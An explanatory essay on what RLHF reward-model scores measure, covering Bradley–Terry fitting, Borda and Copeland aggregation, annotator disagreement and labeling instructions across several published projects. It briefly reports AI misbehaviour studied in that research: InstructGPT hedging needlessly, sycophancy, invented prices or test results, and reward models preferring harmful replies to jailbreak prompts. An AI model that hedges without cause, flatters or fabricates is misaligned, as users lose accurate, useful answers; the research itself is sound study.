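P(A chosen) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below t. With both spreads equal to 1, a gap of 0.74 between the means gives a probability of 70 percent. With both spreads equal to 2, a gap of 1.48 gives 70 percent as well. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every mean and every spread never changes a predicted choice, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spreads are.

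To fix this, they add labels for individual responses, which place each one below a low quality threshold, above a high one, or in between. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84 percent chance of passing the low one and a 50 percent chance of passing the high one. On a normal curve, half the values lie above the mean, and 84 percent lie above the point one standard deviation below it. The mean must then be 1 and the standard deviation 2.

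The thresholds determine the size of the spread, but it's less clear whose uncertainty the spread measures. For the comparisons, Fang and colleagues train on the share of annotators who preferred each response, which suggests that the spread measures disagreement among people. But they generated the quality labels for single responses from the scores of other reward models and of language models acting as judges, because existing datasets mostly lack such labels. Each response got one set of threshold labels, computed from a single score, and the labels don't record whether people disagreed. Training fits the spread to both kinds of data at once.

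*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from inconsistent labels, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from unfamiliar material. Its reward model also learns a mean and a spread, but it averages the sigmoid over the possible scores, so a larger spread pulls the probability towards one half. If the means differ by 0.85 and the difference has a spread of 2, the probability of choosing A is about 63 percent instead of 70. The method then computes a single uncertainty number for each response, based on how much its range of possible scores overlaps with those of other responses.

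They tested this number in two ways. To imitate inconsistent labeling, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of the training data. Uncertainty rose as they swapped more pairs, up to half of them, then fell as the reversed labels became the majority. They also tested the model on material unlike its training data, including mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese, where it was more uncertain than on ordinary chat. Groups of five standard reward models, whose disagreement is a common measure of uncertainty, did poorly on both tests.

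The test with swapped labels shows that low uncertainty doesn't mean a ranking is correct. A model trained on thoroughly reversed labels had low uncertainty because the labels were consistent. Similarly, if every annotator had made the discount mistake, a reward model could rank $96 above $100 with very little uncertainty. On the quality reading, developers can learn something from the spread about the evidence they have collected, but they can't use it to detect an error that the annotators share.

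Since one number rises for both reasons, developers can't tell from it what to do. Collecting more labels would help with unfamiliar legal questions, but it wouldn't make people with different tastes agree. Whatever the cause of the uncertainty, Sun, Cheng and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the reward when training the language model. In their experiments, the language model's performance peaked at around 600 training steps and then declined with a standard reward model, while with theirs it kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. The penalty is sensible caution when the reward model faces unfamiliar questions. When people firmly disagree, applying it is a decision about whom to please, because it steers the chatbot away from responses that many of them love.

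A normal curve can't show whether people have split into camps, because it has only one peak. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more flexible reward model that learns a probability distribution over scores for each response. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel curve of the same shape. Because the continuous version is hard to compute, the paper replaces it with a fixed set of ratings, and the model assigns a probability to each. The paper describes the result as a distribution over the response's quality, in which a wide spread indicates that the model is unsure and several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators.

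Suppose such a model gives the soap advice a 70 percent probability of a high rating and a 30 percent probability of a low one. This could mean that 30 percent of annotators dislike the advice, or that the model puts the chance that the advice is good at 70 percent. If quality means getting the stain out, disagreement among annotators doesn't affect how well the soap works. A developer could find out how far annotators disagree by asking more annotators about the same pair, and how firmly they hold their views by asking them again later. Someone would still have to try the advice on a carpet to learn whether it is good.

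## What does the score represent when annotators disagree?

If 60 percent of annotators choose one response over another, a score difference of 0.41 reproduces that split. With three or more responses, an exact fit is often impossible because each response has the same score in every comparison. Training then produces a compromise that follows the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

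Suppose a user asks for a toast to give at a friend's wedding. Toast A is a roast, B is warm with a few jokes, and C is plain. Sixty percent of annotators always rank A over B over C. The other 40 percent think a roast is out of place at a wedding and always rank B over C over A. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

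| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 58 percent of annotators choose B over A, but only 40 percent do. More labels wouldn't correct this, since the example already assumes an unlimited number of them.

### Why the warm toast comes first

Bradley–Terry scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average share of annotators who choose it over a randomly drawn alternative. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B and 60 percent of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, which averages to 0.7. C's Borda score is 0.2. This is equivalent to Jean-Charles de Borda's election rule, in which each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second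 and none to a third. With 100 annotators, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this always happens if the data are unlimited, annotators compare all pairs equally often, and the model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Zermelo's much older chess ratings, which rank players by total points when every pair plays equally often.

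The proof takes two steps. Let p be the share of annotators who choose A over B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

Raising A's score slightly changes this loss at the rate σ(d) − p, the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best scores these differences must cancel out across all of A's comparisons, or moving A's score would lower the loss further. For the toasts, this means

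[σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.6] + [σ(r_A − r_C) − 0.6] = 0

The model's predictions for A must add up to the correct total, even if each one is wrong. Here it predicts 42 and 78 percent, which add up to 120, as do the true figures of 60 and 60.

The second step puts every response up against the same list of opponents. Count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, which adds one half to both its predicted and its actual total, and define

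f(t) = σ(t − r_A) + σ(t − r_B) + σ(t − r_C)

Then f(r_A) = 1.7, f(r_B) = 1.9 and f(r_C) = 0.9, which is twice each Borda score plus one half. Since f always rises as t rises, the response with the larger total must have the larger score. The same argument works for any number of responses. (If everyone prefers one response to all the others, its best score is infinite. Developers can add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite and leaves the order unchanged.)

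### How much people care

A Borda score measures how often people prefer a response, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. That is slightly more convenient for most customers, but some students never learn how they could afford college.

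Suppose 80 percent of customers have high incomes. Mentioning the grant makes a response 1 unit less useful to each of them and 10 units more useful to each low-income customer, so it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per customer on average. But 80 percent of the labels favor the response that leaves the grant out, so the response that mentions it scores 1.39 lower. The labels and scores would be the same if mentioning the grant made the response 1,000 units more useful to each low-income customer.

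In that example, the majority opposes the response that is more useful on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case where the majority always favors the response that is more useful on average, but Bradley–Terry training still ranks the responses incorrectly. The first response has a utility of 10 for 60 percent of people and 0 for the rest. The second has a utility of 3 for 90 percent and 1 for the rest, and the third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people choose the response with the higher average. But the second response gets the highest fitted score because its Borda score is 0.65, compared with 0.6 for the first.

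A better formula wouldn't solve this, because the comparisons record which response each annotator prefers but not by how much. Annotators split 50–50 if a response is worth 3 more than its rival to half the population and 1 less to the other half, which makes it better by 1 on average. They also split 50–50 if it is worth 1 more to half and 3 less to the other half, which makes it worse by 1 on average.

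Annotators tend to choose more consistently when they care more, so how much they waver reveals a little about the strength of their preferences. However, the sigmoid soon flattens out. Someone whose own scores for two responses differ by 5 picks the favorite 99.3 percent of the time, and someone whose scores differ by 50 does so practically always, so their labels look almost the same. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two such annotators, two responses and unlimited data, no method can reliably recover the average of their scores.

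How much this reduces a model's usefulness in practice is less clear. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a theoretical analysis from 2026, finds that training can yield a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the responses that annotators compare resemble what the language model produced before RLHF. It also finds that a mismatch does only moderate damage unless it is extreme. But Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case loss that grows at least in proportion to how decisively annotators choose. The customers in the Pell Grant example choose very decisively, so their labels give almost no hint of how much the choice matters to each of them.

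There is also an argument for ignoring how strongly annotators feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### The other responses in the comparison

No annotator's favorite toast is C, but comparisons with C determine whether A or B scores higher. If annotators compared only A and B, A would score 0.41 higher. A would also come first if they compared A with B and B with C but never A with C. B overtakes A only because 40 percent of annotators put A below C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise shows that the fitted scores depend on which pairs the dataset contains, using three groups of annotators whose combined preferences form a cycle.

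If we then add a second plain toast that differs from C by a few words, annotators rank it alongside C. B's Borda score rises from 0.7 to 0.8 because B has another easy opponent, while A's stays at 0.6. B's lead over A in the fitted scores grows from 0.31 to 0.76, and the predicted share choosing B over A rises from 58 to 68 percent, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A or B.

Near-duplicates like this are common in reward modeling, because the candidates usually come from a language model that phrases the same few answers in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave romantic descriptions the highest average score, but after the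 researchers added near-duplicates to the data, artistic descriptions had the highest average. The researchers built this example to show that near-duplicates can change which answers score highest, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split a weight between them. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of its two responses. If C and its copy each count half, the toasts' scores return to 0, 0.31 and −1.24. In the Paris test, adding the copies barely changed the weighted scores. Developers still have to decide what makes two responses close. A roast with one cruel joke removed might be a near-copy or a different toast.

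### Keeping only the majority's answer

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. For the toasts, that leaves A beating B, A beating C, and B beating C. The theorem still applies, with ones and zeros in place of the percentages, so the scores now rank responses by how many majority contests they win. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so discarding the minority labels changes the winner to A, the roast.

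*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colors. Three rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red wins 7 individual comparisons and blue wins 6, so Borda picks red, although three of the five people put blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive. Blue would win with majority labels.

The difference between the two rules helps reconcile some apparently conflicting statements about reward models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes reward model training as akin to finding Copeland winners. That description fits data with one verdict per pair, but not data that preserve how annotators split. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if it can go against the majority, and show that it doesn't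 do so under mild assumptions. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, the relevant assumption is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. That is common in practice, but a reward model also generalizes across similar pairs judged by different people, which can reintroduce the disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that both rules need only the share of annotators who prefer each response in each pair. Developers could also choose a rule openly after training a model to learn those shares.

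### Whose preference, and what kind of error

The toasts' scores track how often a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. If we read the scores as preferences, they don't describe any single annotator's, because they rank B first, A second and C third, and no annotator holds that ranking. They don't describe the majority's either, since 60 percent prefer A to B. The scores also depend on which alternatives are included, so they change when someone adds another plain toast. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference".

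The labels may also be insincere, because an annotator who understood the training procedure would have a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who like the roast pretended to rank C above B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6.

If the score measures quality, disagreement among annotators is error, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that can support this interpretation. Suppose each annotator's impression of a response is its true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Under very weak further conditions, the fitted scores rank the responses by true quality, even if the errors don't follow the Gumbel distribution that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

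The toast data could not have come from errors that were alike for all three toasts. With such errors, A would beat B 60 percent of the time only if A was better. Since B always beats C, A would then always beat C too, but it loses to C 40 percent of the time. Something about A in particular therefore divides the annotators, and a developer who wants to measure quality has to find out what it is.

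Suppose instead that A, B and C are answers to a medical question. If A is persuasive but false, B is correct, and only 40 percent of annotators noticed the problem with A, then the scores correctly rank B above A, against the majority. But the labels would be identical if A were the best answer and 40 percent of annotators rejected it because it contradicts a popular misconception, and then the ranking would be wrong. The developer can't tell from the theorem about Borda scores which case applies.

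### When annotators answer different questions

Annotators can also disagree because they apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which question they thought they were answering. To study it, they used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which standard applied, so the researchers had a language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard.

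They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. A standard reward model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25 percent for one trained on both. The score from the model trained on both measured neither helpfulness nor harmlessness, and users couldn't tell this from its output.

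Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a spread, and the other assigns a probability to each of ten fixed values. Unlike in some other reward models that learn a spread, the spread here is meant to reflect only hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they calculate

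r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

An r² near 1 means that the responses themselves explain almost all the variation. For the version with a mean and a spread, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The method therefore detected the conflict without any input indicating that there were two standards. Different tastes or a common misconception could also lower r², so a low value doesn't identify the cause.

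The researchers also tried ranking each response by the bottom 1 percent of its range instead of its average. With the ten-value version, the share of harmful responses preferred fell to 13 percent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. This is a sensible way to combine the two standards, because it lets a serious objection about harm outweigh helpfulness. It would not help a response that mentions the Pell Grant, because most customers mildly dislike reading about the grant. The bottom of that response's range reflects their annoyance and gives the students who need the grant even less weight than the average does.

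### In defense of the compromise

B may well be the right toast for a wedding. Every guest ranks it first or second, while 40 percent would rather hear even the plain toast than the roast. Borda's rule tends to favor broadly acceptable responses like this over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. A company that has to give one answer to millions of people could reasonably want that. It could defend the score as a fair way to settle a disagreement, without claiming that B is the best toast or that most people prefer it.

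According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic objection is that the rule can favor bland responses over distinctive ones. A user who asks for a roast doesn't need a response that would offend nobody, and a chatbot can give different people different answers.

Near-duplicates are a more serious problem for this defense. In an election, the candidates are fixed and known to voters before anyone votes, but in reward modeling they depend on what a language model happened to generate. One more plain toast can therefore shift the compromise. Someone who defends Borda's rule as fair should also be able to defend the choice of candidates. The defense is also easier to accept for toasts than for medical answers, where there is little reason to want a compromise between a true answer and a false one.

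### Reward models can't score every response freely

The theorem lets each response have its own score, but a real reward model calculates scores from learned features, so changing how it treats one feature changes the scores of many responses. Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose preferences form a circle: two-thirds of annotators choose the first over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. Matching each result requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The differences around a circle must add up to zero, but these add up to about 2.08, so no set of scores can fit all three results.

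A model with cruder features may not distinguish the first response from the third, in which case it has to give them equal scores and predict an even split. Richer features remove that error but expose the model to more circular preferences, which no single score can fit. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the best overall fit with a moderate number of features.

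Shared features can make a reward model reverse a unanimous preference, which Borda's rule never does. If annotators usually prefer longer responses, a reward model that detects only length will score a 210-word answer above a 200-word one, even if every annotator prefers the shorter one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models that compute the score as a weighted sum of many features. It shows that for Bradley–Terry training, and for each of a broad family of similar methods, there are some features and some group of annotators for which such a reversal occurs. The reversal happens because scoring the unanimous pair wrongly lets the model fit other comparisons better.

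The *Axioms* paper also describes a version of the Copeland rule that respects unanimous preferences under the same restriction. Its results are theoretical, and it does not claim that the rule would train better chatbots. But if the score measures preference, reversing a unanimous preference is a mistake whichever voting rule the developers had in mind, because the annotators did not disagree.

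## What do labeling instructions ask annotators to report?

Developers tell annotators what to judge, so their instructions are the most direct evidence of what they want a score to measure. Suppose an annotator likes the friendly answer to the shirt question, $96, but knows that $100 is correct. An honest annotator would choose $96 if asked which response they like more, and $100 if asked which is more accurate. If asked which response most users would pick, the annotator has to guess about other people. Real instructions are rarely this clear, and how developers choose and check annotators is often as informative as the question they ask.

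### Annotators as stand-ins for researchers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), an early OpenAI project, asked freelance workers to read a news article and "select the best summary". The criteria included being useful and making sense on its own. On a similar task with Reddit posts, one of the researchers and an annotator picked the same summary only 38 percent of the time, though they chose among several summaries, so agreement by chance would be below 50 percent. Annotators rated the trained model's summaries highly, so the project succeeded if the score was meant to measure their preferences, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor.

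Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who took up the work next, saw this as a problem to fix. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they defined their goal as summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They hired annotators because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. New annotators went through paid training, and for some pairs they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers didn't keep annotators who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. Those who stayed could ask questions in a chat room, and researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls.

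The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it captures the essence of the post, and it is clear, accurate, true to the post's purpose, concise and similar in style. The researchers gave no rule for trading one quality against another, but told annotators they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. The researchers gave that feedback, so they also determined how much each quality counted.

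On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. "Our judgments" was therefore not a single standard that annotators could copy. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion may have helped them notice flaws they had missed, as one would expect if some summaries really are better. It may also have produced a compromise that none of them held beforehand.

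*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors labeled data for InstructGPT. To select them, the researchers compared candidates' flags of sensitive text and rankings of responses with their own, using 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff. When labeling training data, the contractors were told to infer what the user wanted and to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers chose this order to avoid some difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were "what we really care about".

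Suppose a user asks for an enthusiastic product review. One response invents impressive test results, and the other is duller but invents nothing. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could choose the first response for training and the second in the evaluation without changing their mind about either. A reward model that fitted the training labels perfectly would rank the pair wrongly by the standard its designers used in the evaluation.

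The evaluation guidelines also told annotators to ask themselves, in borderline cases, "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". So the researchers set the order of priorities for clear cases but asked annotators to imagine being the user and consult their own preferences for close ones.

### Annotators who use their own judgment

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected data for its first helpful and harmless chatbots. Annotators chatted with a model and chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what helpfulness and harmfulness meant. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, so their choice was evidence against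 that reply and didn't indicate that they liked it.

The researchers chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not filter by agreement, and later found that annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. They had tried letting annotators review one another's conversations, but people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to choose between. Filtering by agreement would therefore have removed some of the most interesting contributors.

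*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind split the judgment into parts for its chatbot Sparrow. The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." In one task, annotators tried to make the chatbot break a single rule, then reported whether it had. In another, they picked the best of several replies after saying whether each was plausible and, if the chatbot had searched the web, whether the search result supported it. The search result appeared next to the reply, so annotators could check a claim without doing their own research. All annotators completed a tutorial and comprehension checks, but they still sometimes disagreed about whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

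The researchers trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule judgments. To pick a reply from eight candidates, they combined the two:

combined score = σ(preference score − average preference score) × (typical probability of following a rule)

The typical probability is the geometric mean over all the rules. A reply that scores 2 above average on preference but has a typical probability of 0.5 gets 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. An average reply with a typical probability of 0.95 gets 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, so it ranks higher. The designers weighed popularity against the rules in a formula that anyone can inspect, whereas in most projects each annotator does this privately before choosing a reply.

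### What annotators are for

Coyne argues that projects like these give annotators different jobs, usually without saying so. Annotators can *extend* the designers' judgment, give *evidence* about something, or exercise *authority* over how the system behaves. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. Each job calls for a different way of running the project:

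| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | Example of a question | How to check labels | How to merge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | See whether annotators agree | A single verdict is usually enough |
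| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Don't test for agreement, with the designers or with each other | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Don't test for agreement, with the designers or with each other | Depends on what is fair |

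Coyne classifies the two summary projects and InstructGPT under extension, and Anthropic's data and Sparrow under evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a method in which a developer decides which groups of annotators should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

Annotators' roles correspond fairly well to the possible meanings of a score. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the score estimates the designers' standard. If they give evidence about facts, it estimates quality, at least on factual matters. If they give evidence about a community's views, it estimates preference. Giving annotators authority does not add another quantity for the score to estimate.

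The correspondence is less neat for questions about what other people think. An annotator who says that most people would find a joke offensive can be mistaken, because most people might not. Since annotators can be wrong even about a standard that is entirely a matter of preference, the possibility of error is not enough to show that a score measures quality. It also matters what would correct the error. A survey would settle whether most people find the joke offensive, but it could not show that the shirt originally cost $96.

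Coyne finds three kinds of inconsistency in existing projects. *Self-defeat* means that one part of a project undermines another, as when developers want a community's standards but dismiss annotators who disagree with the designers. *Fragmentation* happens when instructions are so vague that some annotators try to please the designers, some look for the truth and others treat their answers as votes. *Misattribution* happens when what developers tell the public doesn't match what they did. For example, a company might credit its annotators with judgments that it controlled, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

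Self-defeat and fragmentation affect the score itself, making it a blend of answers to different questions. Misattribution leaves the score unchanged but makes the developers' description of it false. For example, if a company removes every annotator who disagrees with its staff and then advertises that its chatbot reflects the public's preferences, it misinforms users about what the score measures.

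Coyne cites InstructGPT as one example of fragmentation. Its annotators had to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks they would not know whether to apply company policy, their own sense of these words or the community's. This seems too harsh, since the guidelines define each word with examples. All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do. However, people can feel sure of an instruction and still understand it differently, and InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

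Some of these roles can be combined coherently. Annotators can serve as both extension and evidence when the designers only want correct answers. Coyne also thinks they can serve as both evidence and authority, as jurors do. A jury's verdict counts both because jurors tend to get it right and because of how the court selected them. Annotators can't be both extension and authority, because annotators trained to agree with the designers have no independent say.

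Coyne's main recommendation is to separate the questions. Designers could choose the chatbot's tone themselves, consult a community about offensiveness, ask knowledgeable people about drug dosages, and let a representative group decide how to handle political controversies. Someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts, and Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same choice of roles.

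### Testing the roles on Anthropic's data

Anthropic's project is hard to classify this way. Coyne puts it under evidence because the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" and did not remove people for disagreeing. But the annotators' task page linked to much more directive instructions. In one example, a user asks the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, and the assistant answers $317. The researchers called this "a terrible response" that annotators should never reward, because the assistant could not have known the price.

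Suppose an annotator looked up the flight and found that it did cost $317. An annotator reporting whether the answer was true would favor it, while one applying the researchers' judgment would reject it. The quality reading could support either choice, depending on whether a lucky guess counts as a good answer. The researchers have the better argument, since a chatbot that learns to invent prices will usually get them wrong. If so, their instruction was a sensible correction to the evidence, not just an expression of their taste. On the same page, the researchers also write that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, which looks more like a house style.

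A single choice between two replies can reflect the annotator's view of the facts, the researchers' rule about guessing, the company's preferred tone, and what the annotator personally found helpful. Coyne would call the result fragmentation, although the researchers might reply that good conversation has all these elements and that separating them would lose something.

The researchers' response to disagreement is better evidence than the wording of the instructions. Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed 63 percent of the time. A team that wanted annotators to reproduce its own judgment would have retrained or replaced them, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but Anthropic kept the labels. That supports Coyne's classification but leaves open what the labels are evidence of. If helpfulness is a matter of fact, annotators or researchers are often wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't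 show which. If it is a matter of preference, the labels are a poor survey, because at one stage about 20 prolific annotators had produced roughly 80 percent of the data.

Instructions also show only what developers requested. The instructions on the linked page were to fact-check specific claims and be suspicious of web addresses. But Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking, and that annotators often preferred replies with links that did not work. Asking annotators to check accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that a score fitted to their choices measures it.

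### Does the wording change the labels?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. *Descriptive* annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, which a researcher needs when studying what people find hateful. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them to apply one view set out in the designers' guidelines, which a social media company needs when enforcing its content policy. A Bradley–Terry score fits the preference reading better when the labels are descriptive, and is closer to the designers' standard when they are prescriptive.

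They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The third group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

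| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria question, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators in the descriptive group would have agreed about 67 percent of the time by chance, so their 73.9 percent agreement rate is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Annotators with detailed guidelines got almost four-fifths of the way.

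The group with the short definition is the most relevant to reward modeling. Its question referred to criteria, as if there were a standard to apply, but its members disagreed with each other as much as people who gave their personal feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. If the same is true of chatbot responses, a developer who asks "Which is more helpful?" and adds a one-line definition will mostly collect personal opinions, even though the question sounds like it is about quality.

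The experiment is limited evidence about reward models because annotators judged single posts on one contentious subject. People may need less guidance to agree on whether a recipe works or a date is correct. High agreement also shows only that annotators applied the guidelines consistently. Careful annotators would also have agreed if the guidelines had classified every insult as hate speech.

Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility about what can be known, and they suspected that this instruction led InstructGPT to hedge. Asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as what the pumpkin is made of. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They did not test their suspicion by training a second model without the instruction, and they called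 for more study of how instructions affect labels.

Developers can also change the labels by limiting how annotators check an answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) collected 1,330 comparisons of responses about 266 common misconceptions. It asked annotators which response was better and told them not to check facts with outside sources. Under these instructions, annotators can report what they already know and which response convinces them. Someone who shares the misconception has no way to discover it, whereas Sparrow's annotators had a search result in front of them. The two groups' labels therefore carry different amounts of information about the truth, even though both groups may mean the same thing by "better".

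### When an AI applies the instructions

Developers who use an AI labeler don't have to recruit or train anyone, and the written prompt largely replaces the screening, feedback and chat rooms used with human annotators. They can also change the question and relabel a whole dataset.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a language model to answer very different labeling questions. For one task, the model answers yes or no to whether a response is harmful. For another, it predicts which of two answers Reddit readers are more likely to upvote, with a reminder that people often upvote what they find entertaining. Readers' actual votes determine whether a prediction is right, so an entertaining but false answer is the right label if it gets more upvotes. A score fitted to these predictions would measure the preferences of Reddit readers, even though no reader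 supplied a label.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness. For harmlessness, it used a language model that applied a list of written principles. In Coyne's view, the designers' choice of principles extends their own judgment, because the principles are specific enough to contain some of their preferences. Coyne also argues that when the model applies a principle, it draws on the text it learned from, which is evidence of what people generally mean by a word such as "harmful". In a later variation, a representative group of the public chooses the principles, so the model extends the group's judgment instead of the designers'.

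Even with written principles, a label can depend on which principle is applied. Suppose a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. A principle of accuracy might favor a list of possible illnesses, one of deferring to experts might favor advice to see a doctor, and one of avoiding anxiety might favor reassurance. Anthropic has explained that its model uses one principle at a time, drawn from the list. If two principles favor opposite responses and are drawn equally often, the drawing procedure will produce a 50–50 split in the labels, and the fitted scores will be equal.

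In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much room principles leave for discretion. They had the language model GPT-4o judge which response, if either, each of 21 principles favored in pairs from two safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles came from a project on public input into AI constitutions. At least two principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favored a response or all those that did favored the same one.

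In pairs where the principles agreed on a response, human annotators chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer. The helpfulness labels went against the principles 20 percent of the time and the safety labels 14 percent, so the question annotators were asked made a difference here too.

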